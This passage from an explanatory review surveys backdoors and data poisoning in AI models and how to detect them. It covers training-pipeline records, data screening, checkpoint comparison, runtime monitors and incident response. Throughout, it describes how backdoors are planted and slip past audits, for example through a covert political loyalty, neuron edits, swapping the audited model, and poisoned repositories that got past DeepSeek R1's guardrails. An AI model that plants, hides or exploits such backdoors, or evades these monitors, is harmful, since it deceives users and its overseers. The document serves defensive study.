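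Suppose ε is one in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000. A sample of 200,000 inputs has an 82% chance of containing no changed input, and the best prediction method has at most a 1,000 ÷ 200,000, or 0.5%, chance of being wrong on a random input. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so this guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers.

The best prediction method also takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. The defender doesn't need to learn the function if it is a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and every input is equally likely. Counting the questions the tree asks about a given input is enough, because an unusually long series suggests a special case added for that input.

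For programs in general, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (a strong method of scrambling programs) both exist. This is true even though the defender has the whole program and, half the time, the trigger.

### Whether poisoned data is enough

In both studies, the attacker has more power than someone who can only plant training data. In Goldwasser and colleagues' study, the attacker edits the finished model or controls the random numbers, and in Christiano and colleagues' study, the attacker chooses the backdoored function directly. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably not produce a backdoor hidden from a tester who has the weights, because earlier defences had found statistical traces of poisoning.

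*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and the rule influences training only through the examples' labels. If training succeeds, the model can tell triggers from other inputs, so the training algorithm has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same algorithm. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker can't plant it this way.

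Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. One rule depended on the size of a single number in a secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models applied it correctly to 86–94% of new lists, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. The other rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both sides scored about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples for this rule but couldn't apply it to new ones.

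The proof helps a defender who already has examples of the trigger, and Kaneko treats getting them as a separate problem. In one experiment, where the defender knew the planted answer, he used an existing search method to find inputs that activated backdoors requiring several phrases at once. The search took little extra effort when the trigger had one or two phrases, but with ten phrases the defender usually failed to recover the rule even with 10,000 examples. The proof also doesn't show that a defender can detect a backdoor. A rule based on one rare phrase is easy to learn from examples but can be very hard to find without them.

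The proof also does not cover every attack on training data. An attacker who writes the poisoned examples can choose their wording as well as their labels, and could in principle use the wording to pass information about the secret rule to the model. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic secrecy this way. An outsider who plants web pages therefore has no known way to get the guarantee in Goldwasser and colleagues' first theorem. A malicious supplier or an insider with access to the weights can get it by editing the finished model.

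## Monitoring the training pipeline

Many comparisons with a clean reference model need material that exists only if someone saved it during training. A developer who has kept the data, the recipe and earlier versions can make almost any of the reference models described so far. One who has kept only the finished weights can make very few. What to keep depends on the comparisons a tester may later want to make:

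| Later comparison | What the developer has to keep |
|---|---|
| The suspect against its base model | The exact base weights, and proof that nobody has changed them |
| The suspect against an earlier version | A copy of the model from before each new data source |
| The suspect against a clean twin | The full recipe, including code, settings, random seeds and the order of the examples |
| The suspect against a model retrained without one source | Every version of the data, with the source of each example |
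| A search of the data for planted examples | The data themselves, including anything deleted later |

Records of who could read or change each file show which copies a suspected insider could have accessed, and therefore which ones can still serve as a reference.

The clean reference has to be a copy saved before the model trained on the first poisoned document. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues inserted during pretraining survived three further stages of training on clean data, so a copy saved between any two of those stages would have contained it.

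Source records help once someone reports an attack. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a security researcher who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. The text later let users get around the safety guardrails of DeepSeek's R1 model. A developer who records the address and collection date of every document can find the other documents from the same repositories.

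*Pick Your Poison* (2026) gives a reason to record the training recipe and random seeds. In one experiment, a set of poisoned examples never worked when the training algorithm used all the data for each weight update. When it used small batches, as is usual, the same data gave an attack success rate of up to 71%, depending on the seed. Someone who retrained with the wrong settings could get a harmless model from poisoned data and conclude that the data were clean.

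### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and in practice nobody can make a second file with the same code. A digital signature is a code calculated from a file with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If a developer hashes every dataset and checkpoint on arrival and signs the list of hashes, a tester can later confirm that the files have not changed and that the holder of the key approved them.

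The publisher of the image collection LAION-400M distributes a list of web addresses, not the images, so an attacker who buys an expired address can put a different picture there. If the publisher hashed the original picture, comparing hashes will reveal the change. Resizing a picture also changes its hash, so this check rejects some harmless images.

A matching hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since someone calculated its hash. If an attacker's text was already on a web page when the developer collected the page, the poisoned file will pass every later hash check. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with shared plugins for AI agents. One malicious plugin can spread to every agent that installs it automatically, and checking hashes doesn't reveal the harm.

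Proof of who published a file has a similar limit, because someone who steals a publisher's credentials can publish under that publisher's name. The software security company StepSecurity describes an attacker who used a stolen publishing token to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python code.

Someone also has to carry out the check. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw called Plugin4Shell that affected four major coding agents. Each agent looked up the hash of a plugin's reviewed version but never verified that the code it received matched.

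An insider who can alter the data may also be able to recalculate the hashes. The usual protection is a log in which each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks every link after it. The insider could still rebuild the whole chain undetected unless someone outside the team holds a copy of the latest hash.

Signed checkpoints also protect against attacks that leave no trace in the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that an attacker plants without any training, by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. Any such edit would change the checkpoint's hash. The attacker needs to be able to change the stored weights, and a compromised account or storage system could provide that access, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec,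 2026). Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

### Auditing the model or checking the data

Lamerton and Roger tried both approaches on their politically loyal models. The planted behaviour, which they call a narrow secret loyalty, is a hidden tendency to advance one person's interests under particular conditions. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-Instruct models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 artificial conversations. In many of these, the model refused because the user didn't hold extreme views or the request involved a different politician.

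The refusals made the loyalty much narrower. When the researchers left them out, the 7-billion-parameter model also misbehaved in 22% of conversations without the extreme views and 19% of conversations about other politicians. The divergence penalty described earlier kept all these models within 0.006 nats of their base models on ordinary chats.

The auditors could only send inputs and read outputs. They had five techniques with fixed prompts:

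- asking the model about its loyalties
- writing the start of its answer for it
- writing the start of its private notes for it
- dropping the usual chat format
- letting it write both sides of a conversation

Each technique used ten prompts, and each model answered every prompt three times. The researchers repeated the audit with different amounts of inside information. When the auditors didn't know who the politician was, none of the 450 answers from each model revealed the loyalty, even though a third of the prompts drew on knowledge of what kind of user activates it. Once the auditors knew the politician, the best technique revealed the loyalty in 17% of answers from the 7-billion-parameter model and in 10% to 13% from the other two.

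Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations, also couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from the originals until it was given both the politician and the condition. Even then, the loyal 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the behaviour in 40% of conversations, while the original gave answers that looked loyal in 70%. An auditor without the original for comparison could easily have mistaken a clean model for a loyal one.

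An auditor can confirm a suspicion by swapping in other politicians. With full information, the fixed prompts drew loyal answers from the 7-billion-parameter model 18% of the time for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. Without a suspicion, the auditor would need 200,000 conversations to test 100 possible politicians under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination.

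For the check on the data, the researchers trained three more 7-billion-parameter models. Each was exposed to poisoned examples about 48,000 times, but they varied the amount of ordinary chat mixed in. They then had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random conversations from each training set for how concerning they were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Precision is the share of top-rated conversations that really were poisoned:

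| Poisoned share of the data | Loyalty appears when it should | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

With only one poisoned conversation among the three that got the top rating, the true precision could be anywhere from 1% to 91%. The monitor gave the top rating to two harmless conversations in every sample, so precision probably fell mainly because there were fewer poisoned conversations.

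Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. But if about 2% of harmless conversations get the top rating, a clean dataset would also lead to one. The investigator would have to read the flagged conversations. This would be quick here because the poisoned ones encouraged acts such as political violence.

Rarer poison would be much harder to find. In these samples, the monitor gave its top rating to roughly 40% of the expected number of poisoned conversations. In a set of a million conversations with 1,000 poisoned ones, it would flag about 400 of those and about 20,000 harmless ones, a precision of 2%. It would also have to process the whole set, because a random sample of 100 would have only about a 10% chance of including any poison.

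The attacker faces a trade-off, however, because complicated behaviour seems to need more poison. A backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response sentence worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. The loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations, which leaves far more poison for a data check to find. But Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker may be able to make poison out of examples that look innocent.

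The three additional models also show that average divergence from the base model reveals little about poison. Their divergence was 0.021 to 0.024 nats, several times that of the main models, and it was lowest in the model with the largest share of poison. The extra training on ordinary chat probably caused most of this divergence.

The study is good evidence that checking the data can reveal what asking the model a few hundred questions does not. Nobody compared the models' weights or activations, so the study is not evidence against comparing a model with its base.

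### Screening text with a small reference model

A reference model can also make the data check more precise. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, use one to screen a fine-tuning set before training. Their method has four steps:

1. A small model trained for the same task, such as translation, answers every prompt in the set.
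2. The method splits each answer in the training data into sentences. For each sentence, it calculates the share of pairs of neighbouring words that also occur in the small model's answer. The lowest share becomes the example's score.
3. Examples with scores below a threshold are suspicious. The method groups them by the words in their answers, giving more weight to words that are rare in the set.
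4. It keeps the group whose answers vary most and removes the others, because poisoned examples tend to repeat the attacker's wording.

Suppose a translation in the training set reads "The shop closes at six today. Get out of my way!" and the small model translates the original as "The store closes at six today." Three of the first sentence's five word pairs match, but none of the second sentence's four do, so the example scores zero and is suspicious. Scoring the whole answer at once would have partly hidden the insult behind the correct translation.

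In the main tests, the attacker added insults like this to between 1% and 5% of the examples in two sets of Chinese–English translations. The triggers were rare words, pairs of interjections or a certain sentence structure. The method removed 96.2% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples, with a false positive rate of 0.0%. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on the remaining data never responded to the trigger, whereas without screening it responded 80% to 92% of the time. An older method, which looks for words that make a sentence improbable, caught every example with a rare-word trigger but also removed 77% to 85% of the clean examples.

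The reference model needs less than a tenth as many parameters as the model being trained, and it doesn't have to perform the task very well. If it translates a clean example badly, the grouping step can still keep that example from being flagged as poisoned. But Chen and colleagues assume that the same attacker has not poisoned the reference model.

The method is also better suited to tasks like translation, where two good outputs usually share many words. Two good answers to an open question may share very few, so most of a dataset of such answers would look suspicious. Poisoned conversations like Lamerton and Roger's, which express the same loyalty in many different ways, might not form a tight group. And if the suspicious examples in a clean dataset fall into several groups, the method will needlessly remove all but one group.

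### Screening images with trusted examples

A small set of trusted examples can take the place of a trusted model. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, assume that the defender has about 30 clean images of each class. The defender first trains a classifier on all the suspect data, poison included, and records its activations (here called features) for every image. For each training image, the method then finds the weighted average of the trusted images with the same label that comes closest to its features, and subtracts it:

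residual = image's features − closest average of trusted images' features

Suppose a class has two trusted images, with the invented features (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0):

| Training image | Features | Closest average | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Poisoned | (0.5, 1.5, 3) | (0.5, 1.5, 0) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Poisoned | (1, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 3) |

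The two poisoned images have different features but the same residual, because subtracting the ordinary content leaves only the effect of the trigger. A large residual doesn't prove that an image is poisoned, since 30 trusted images can't cover everything a clean image might contain. The method therefore looks for a shift that many images in a class share, and continues only with classes where this shift is far stronger than usual. Within such a class, it removes images whose residuals extend unusually far in the shared direction, using the trusted images' residuals to set the limit.

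Yang, Huang and colleagues tested the method on up to twelve attacks on each of three image datasets. On average, it caught more than 99.5% of the poisoned images in each dataset, with false positive rates of 1.96% on CIFAR-10, 0.43% on CIFAR-100 and 0.23% on Tiny ImageNet. It removed nothing from the original, unpoisoned datasets. Without the comparison between classes, the false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%.

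A detection method with a low false positive rate can still remove many clean images from one class. In one test, 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images were poisoned with a small patch. By the published rates, the method removed about 491 of them, along with about 505 clean images. If all the clean images it removed came from the attacked class, that class lost about a tenth of its clean images.

The method assumes that the attacker has a single target class. Gu and colleagues' attack, which made a classifier label every marked digit as the next one up, would affect all ten classes, so no single class might stand out. The trusted set also grows with the number of classes. CIFAR-100 would need 3,000 images at thirty per class, equal to 6% of the training set's size, and they must come from a source the attacker couldn't reach.

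### Comparing successive checkpoints

If the developer saves checkpoints during training, a tester can compare the outputs, activations or weights of consecutive checkpoints, much as BaFFLe compares versions of a model after every round of federated learning. The difference between two checkpoints reflects only what the model learned in between, so there is less harmless change to hide the poison, and anything suspicious points to the data used in that interval.

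Microsoft's security team advises organisations to check each new checkpoint against its claimed base model before deployment and at every update. Pogorelec explains that legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while implanted neurons involve large changes in a few places. Microsoft's researchers found that AI agents could spot such edits when asked to look, but that reliable detection required the original weights. Concentrated changes are a sign of direct editing, but data poisoning may not produce them, because poisoned examples change the weights through the same training process as clean ones.

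Comparing only consecutive versions can miss gradual change. Suppose clean versions usually differ by up to two percentage points in how often they refuse harmful requests, and poisoned data lowers this rate by one point per version. No single step looks unusual, but after 20 versions the rate has fallen by 20 points. The tester also needs to compare each new version with an old, trusted one, although that comparison includes many more harmless changes.

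Comparing checkpoints is less informative if the developer shuffles all the data together, as is common in pretraining, because poisoned documents are then spread throughout training and no interval isolates them. A developer can instead hold back a new data source, train two copies of one checkpoint, one with the source and one without it, and compare the results. This applies the idea of Reject On Negative Impact to a whole source instead of a single email. It roughly doubles the compute needed for that stretch of training, and a short trial may contain too few poisoned documents to plant the backdoor.

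Storing checkpoints is relatively cheap. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, so 100 checkpoints need 14 terabytes. Resuming training from a checkpoint also requires the training algorithm's internal state, which is usually several times larger than the weights. The compute needed for testing depends on the method. For each pair of models, Bulut's output comparison needs twelve forward passes, while activation-matched fine-tuning needs a short training run.

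### Retraining without a suspected source

The most direct way to find out whether a source planted a backdoor is to remove it, train again by the same recipe and compare the two models. For large language models, a common estimate of the cost is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training Souly and colleagues' largest model, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, takes about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations. Retraining it from the start without one small source takes almost as many. If the source entered when training was 80% complete and the developer has a checkpoint from just before, the developer only needs to repeat the last 20%.

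Testing 16 sources one at a time takes 16 retraining runs. A developer could instead remove half of them, check whether the backdoor remains, and keep halving the group that seems to contain the poison, which would take four runs. This shortcut can fail if the attacker spread the poison over several sources. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are just enough to plant a backdoor, and each half of the sources contains 125. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, so removing either half might eliminate the backdoor, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the other half is clean.

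Removing data can change a model even if the data were harmless, so the experiment needs a control. Yang, Huang and colleagues retrained one classifier without the images their method had flagged, and another without the same number of randomly chosen images from each class. These were the average attack success rates:

| Image collection | After random removal | After removing flagged images |
|---|---|---|
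| CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.5% | 0.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 59.6% | 0.1% |

With the flagged images removed, overall accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points of that of a classifier trained on the original clean data. The control shows that the backdoor disappeared because the right images were removed, not because the training set was smaller.

The researchers knew the triggers and could measure attack success directly. A developer who doesn't know the trigger has to look for other differences between the original and retrained models, and random variation between training runs can hide them. Given the results in *Pick Your Poison*, a backdoor might disappear after retraining because the seed changed, not because the source was removed. The developer should therefore also retrain several times with the source still included, which is affordable for fine-tuning but rarely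 for pretraining.

### What developers are asked to do, and what they do

In joint guidance on AI data security published in May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies advised organisations to track where their data came from, verify files with hashes and use digital signatures for trusted revisions. NIST's taxonomy recommends that publishers of web-scale datasets provide hashes and that anyone who downloads the data check them. Checking hashes protects against someone replacing the data after publication, but not against text that was already poisoned when it was published.

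The research organisation Forethought goes further. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes three levels of protection for AI companies:

| | Audits the trained model | Prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model | Tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
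| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

Under Plan C, an attacker can fine-tune a copy of the model and swap it for the one that passed the audit, without poisoning any data. Data records can't prevent this, so someone also has to check that the deployed model's hash matches the audited checkpoint's.

Forethought considers Plan A the most effective long-term solution. It also advises extra care with data generated partway through training, because an attacker with access to the unfinished model might be able to design innocent-looking examples that push its weights in a chosen direction. If an attacker could repeatedly test poison against the company's data filters, the company might have to restrict who knows how the filters work.

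Banerjee and Aarne call for auditable records of what data a developer used and where the data came from, strict access controls, and tamper-proof logs. They also want NIST to write voluntary security frameworks and the US government to organise exercises in which security companies try to poison leading models.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people who download models look more closely at where a model came from and screen its behaviour. One of the paper's backdoored coding models scored higher than the clean version on one of two benchmarks, so a user choosing by that score would have picked the backdoored one.

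There is much less evidence about what developers actually do. A research note that Forethought calls rough offers only a suspicion that the leading AI companies are at Plan C. Banerjee and Aarne judge that infrastructure security, data auditing, model auditing and control during deployment are significantly underdeveloped, and doubt that market incentives alone will change this. Syros and colleagues write that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

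Some developers of open models publish much of what is needed to train a clean twin. Hu and colleagues, for example, based their training pipeline on the published recipe for OLMo 3. With such a recipe and the data, an outsider with enough compute can train a model for comparison. But the recipe alone doesn't prove that the developer used it to produce the released weights.

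## Monitoring a deployed model

Before release, a tester has to guess the trigger. Once the model is in use, real triggers may appear in ordinary requests, as they do with Hu and colleagues' backdoor, which responds to file paths in the victim's own folders. The operator (whoever runs the model for its users) can then observe the planted behaviour directly. However, live requests don't come with correct answers. When a car's classifier labels a stop sign "speed limit", nobody records the correct label, so the operator can't calculate accuracy or build a confusion matrix. A clean reference model partly makes up for the missing answers, because its response to the same request shows roughly what an unpoisoned model would have done.

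### Drift and poisoning

A deployed model's results can also change without any poisoning. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answer to a given input changes. The first snow of winter causes data drift for a road-sign classifier, while concept drift occurs for a spam filter when users start reporting a newsletter they used to want. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) points out that concept drift is harder to observe because the inputs can look the same as before.

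If the weights stay fixed, a backdoor has been in the model since its release, and the only later change is the arrival of triggered inputs. Ordinary monitoring tools are unlikely to detect these inputs. Many of the techniques listed in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and practitioners' writing, compare the overall distributions of recent and older data, and a few triggered requests among a million barely change the recent distribution.

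Drift alarms are also poor evidence of poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) ran a drift detector during poisoning attacks on a system for networks of connected devices, and very few of the alarms coincided with the poisoning. If a model keeps learning from live data, as many spam filters do, an attacker can also cause drift by poisoning that data. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) examines how such attacks affect drift detectors.

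Running a clean reference model on the same inputs gives better evidence. Snow covering road signs causes both models to make more mistakes of many kinds, whereas a sticker that activates a backdoor causes only the suspect model to give the attacker's answer. Editing the sticker out of the picture stops this. The comparison is less clear if the reference model was trained on older data, because the two models may handle snow differently. A sudden change right after an update suggests that the update caused it, but the update may be faulty rather than poisoned.

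### Running a reference beside the live model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, run a second, less capable language model alongside the suspect while it writes:

1. The suspect proposes the next four tokens.
2. The reference model processes all four in one forward pass and calculates its own probability for each.
3. The system divides the suspect's probability for each token by the reference's.
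4. If the result is 20 or more, the system discards that token and everything after it, inserts the reference's choice and lets the suspect continue.

If the suspect model gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 900 and the system replaces the token. But the system never replaces a token to which the reference gives a probability above 0.05, because the suspect's probability cannot exceed 1. The system could therefore miss a backdoor that changes "yes" to "no" where both answers are plausible.

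On five backdoored models with 7 billion parameters, the method reduced attack success rates of 20% to 77% to at most 3%. Generating text took 1.3 times as long on average, and the quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. Like other methods that compare probabilities, it requires two models that don't share a backdoor and that split text into the same tokens, but it still worked when the reference model had a different attacker's backdoor. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) retested the method on newer models. Attack success was 1.3% on Llama 3 but 12.3% on Gemma 2, and running the reference model doubled the memory needed.

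Repairing answers in this way is easier than identifying triggered requests. The system replaced up to 5% of the tokens in ordinary answers. Even at a 1% replacement rate, a 200-token answer would have an 87% chance of containing at least one replacement, if replacements occur independently. In one attack, which adds a short line to computer code, triggered answers had a smaller share of replaced tokens than ordinary ones. An operator who logs disagreements should therefore record which tokens differ and what effect they would have, as well as how many there are.

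### Answers that are suspiciously stable

An older method for images needs no reference model. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each incoming image with several randomly chosen clean ones and runs the classifier on every blend. The classifier's answers varied for blends of a handwritten 8 with other digits, but when the 8 had the trigger, a small square in the corner, it classified every blend as a 7, the attacker's target. The method measures this variation as entropy and flags any image whose entropy is below a threshold. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean images, it missed less than 1% of triggered ones overall.

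STRIP works because the trigger overrides whatever else is in the image. A backdoor that responds to a sticker only on stop signs may stop working when the image is blended with others. Later results vary accordingly. *STEP* (2026) found STRIP nearly perfect on audio triggers that work with any recording. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) adapted STRIP to models that label every pixel of an image and found that the scores of clean and poisoned images overlapped heavily.

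*When the World Lies* (2026) tested STRIP on models that predict what will happen next so that a controller can choose an action. When the trigger was a patch, STRIP always scored triggered inputs as more suspicious than clean ones. For another kind of trigger, it did so only 72% of the time because its blending obscured the trigger. Checking an earlier stage of the model's processing solved that problem. The original version was too slow for real-time control because it had to run the model extra times, and an attacker can also train the model to treat blended triggers as clean.

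Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, consider repeated runs too slow for language models as well, and look for suspicious stability within a single answer, flagging it if the model gives more than ten tokens in a row a probability above 99%. The method caught nearly every triggered answer in most tests, with few false alarms. However, the main attack planted one fixed command. If a tenth of 10,000 training examples are poisoned, a model trained for three passes is trained on the planted text 3,000 times and on each ordinary answer three times. A backdoor with no fixed wording, such as Lamerton and Roger's political loyalty, would probably not produce such a run of near-certain tokens. The method might also flag harmless text that the model has memorised, such as a software licence.

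### Checking activations on live requests

Watch the Weights takes its directions from the difference between the suspect model's weights and the base model's, and flags any request that produces a more extreme value along one of them than all earlier requests. For the model on which it caught only 67% of triggered conversations, Zhong and Raghunathan report that it had flagged 27% by the time the model finished processing the prompt. The other detections came while the model was generating its answer, when a service that shows answers word by word would already have delivered part of the harmful text.

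The method also updates its records after each flag, so the first triggered request can raise the limit too far for identical requests to set a new record. An operator should keep flagged requests out of the records until someone has examined them.

Min and colleagues' own monitor doesn't need a base model. It measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next and compares the pattern with the pattern for 200 clean requests. It reduced average attack success to between 0.7% and 4.2% on four models, excluding two backdoored versions that misbehaved even without the trigger. But it also blocked 12% to 16% of clean requests, although its threshold was meant to block 10%. The clean examples have to match the model's actual use, because general instructions didn't work as a baseline for email or questions about code. Data drift would therefore probably cause more false alarms.

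### Ten triggered requests in a million

Suppose a service receives one million requests a day, ten of which contain the trigger. Its monitor catches all ten and has a false positive rate of 1%:

| | Triggered | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 10,000 | 10,010 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 989,990 | 989,990 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

Of one day's 10,010 alarms, 10 would be correct, a precision of 0.1%. Reviewing them all at two minutes each would take 333 hours. Min and colleagues' monitor would raise at least 120,000 false alarms a day.

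Watch the Weights could do much better, because records become rarer over time. With 1,280 directions, its theoretical limit is about 1,800 false alarms on the service's second day and about 90 on its thirtieth. These figures hold only if the traffic doesn't drift, since a new kind of customer or a sudden trend would set many records.

Checking a random 1% of requests saves computation but misses nearly all the triggered ones. On average, the sample contains 0.1 of the day's ten triggered requests, and there is a 90% chance that it contains none. Over 30 days, it would contain about three and produce about 3,000 false alarms, so precision is still 0.1%. If the operator can't check everything, it makes more sense to check every request that could do serious damage, such as those in which an agent is about to run a command.

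### Grouping the alarms

Triggered requests usually have something in common, whereas most false alarms don't. Suppose the operator sorts the day's alarms into groups, the false alarms fall evenly and at random among them, and all ten real ones fall into the same group:

| Number of groups | False alarms per group | Alarms in the group with the triggered requests | Other groups with at least as many alarms by chance |
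|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 110 | about 17 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 3 or 4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 11 | practically none |

The real group doesn't stand out among 100 broad topics, but among 10,000 narrow groups it has eleven alarms instead of the usual one. Someone can read all eleven in half an hour.

The best way to group alarms depends on the attack. Grouping by user would expose an attacker who sends the trigger ten times, but not a backdoor that ten different people activate by accident. Grouping by topic would help if the trigger is a topic. For agents, grouping by requested action is often the most useful because the action shows the attacker's purpose. If a poisoned coding assistant of the kind Minnich and colleagues warn about downloads code from the attacker's server, the alarms will share the server's address even if the prompts have nothing in common.

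In practice, false alarms also cluster. For example, a popular new software library could cause hundreds of alarms about downloads from the same unfamiliar address. The operator should therefore compare the number of alarms in each group with that group's number on earlier days, and read a few of the requests before drawing conclusions.

A second test of a different kind can also reduce the number of alarms. If it too has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms remain, and precision rises to 9%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because an unusual but harmless request may trigger both tests.

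### Repeating the same probes

Instead of judging each request, an operator can run a fixed set of probe inputs after every update and compare the results with those of the previous version. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, show how sensitive even a tiny probe can be. They send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which some services return with the answer. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers repeat the request and calculate

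difference = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

The method then shuffles the two sets of recordings together many times to measure how often chance alone produces a difference that large. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions.

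There is little public evidence that anyone compares live traffic with a clean reference model to look for backdoors. The closest example is a research project in which Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a supplier offers a model) every hour for more than four months and found dozens of likely changes. The project looked for changes of any kind, and new hardware, a compressed copy of the model and a planted backdoor can all trigger the same alert.

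A deployed chatbot can be changed without authorisation. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with altered standing instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Probing won't reveal a backdoor that was already there when monitoring began, because the model's behaviour doesn't change. A dishonest supplier could also recognise the probe "x" and send it to the old model, so a tester should vary the probes. Working out what changed is harder than detecting a change, because an attacker can suppress the planted words on ordinary text, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did.

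### Investigating an alarm and rolling back

An operator can investigate an alarm only with records made at the time:

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| The full input, including standing instructions and any files or web pages the model read | Any part of it may contain the trigger |
| The output and any actions the model took | To find out what harm it did, and to whom |
| The exact model version, identified by its hash, and its settings | To repeat the request under the same conditions |
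| The reference model's version and answer | To check whether the reference was the one that changed |
| A trusted earlier version and the software to run it | To replace the suspect |

Privacy limits how much of this data an operator can store. One compromise is to delete ordinary requests after a few weeks and keep flagged ones longer, with access restricted to investigators. Removing personal details from the logs can also remove the trigger, which in some of Hughes and colleagues' models is a politician's name.

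The investigator first repeats the request several times on the stored version of the deployed model and on the clean reference model. If only the deployed model misbehaves, the investigator removes parts of the input until the misbehavior stops, then adds the likely trigger to unrelated prompts to confirm its effect. The investigator then searches the logs for that trigger to find who else it affected.

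Rolling back means replacing the suspect model with a saved version thought to predate the poisoning. Before switching, the operator should check that version's hash and run the triggered requests on it, because it may already have the backdoor. The older version may also have faults that later updates fixed. Until the investigation is over, nobody should use the affected model's answers as training data, since they could pass the planted behaviour on to its successor.

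If there is no trusted version, the developer has to retrain. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) do this with a deliberately poisoned reference model. A network usually learns poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, so they start with the half of the data that a first model fits best. They train the reference on this half, make it unlearn the rest, and use it to choose a new set of likely poisoned examples. After repeating this several times, they discard the examples that the reference identifies as poisoned and train a new model on the others. Attack success fell below 2% in their tests, but they tested image classifiers, and most of the attacks poisoned 10% of the data. The method also requires the original training data.

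### What a customer can do

A customer with only query access can still watch for changes in a model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that records a baseline of ordinary answers and tests later answers against it. The method works without log probabilities, which are available from only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers. The customer can also send some requests to another company's model and log where the two models disagree, although many disagreements will be harmless.

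In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) feed each of a model's answers back to it as the next prompt, so that the text drifts towards whatever the model learned in fine-tuning. This exposed backdoors in five of six models, even from starting prompts such as a coffee recipe. It worked for only 19.2% of combinations of model and starting prompt, so a customer needs to try several prompts. The customer must also be able to recognise a malicious answer. Hughes and colleagues mention a simpler check, which is to ask the model whether it has been modified, as some tampered models will confirm this if questioned in the right way.

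*Probe before You Talk* (2025) checks individual requests by attaching each one to a harmful question that the model normally refuses. If the model's response to the question then changes markedly, the request probably contains a trigger. The method suits backdoors that disable refusals, but it works poorly on varied traffic. In Zhong and Raghunathan's tests on five models with such backdoors, it caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 2%.

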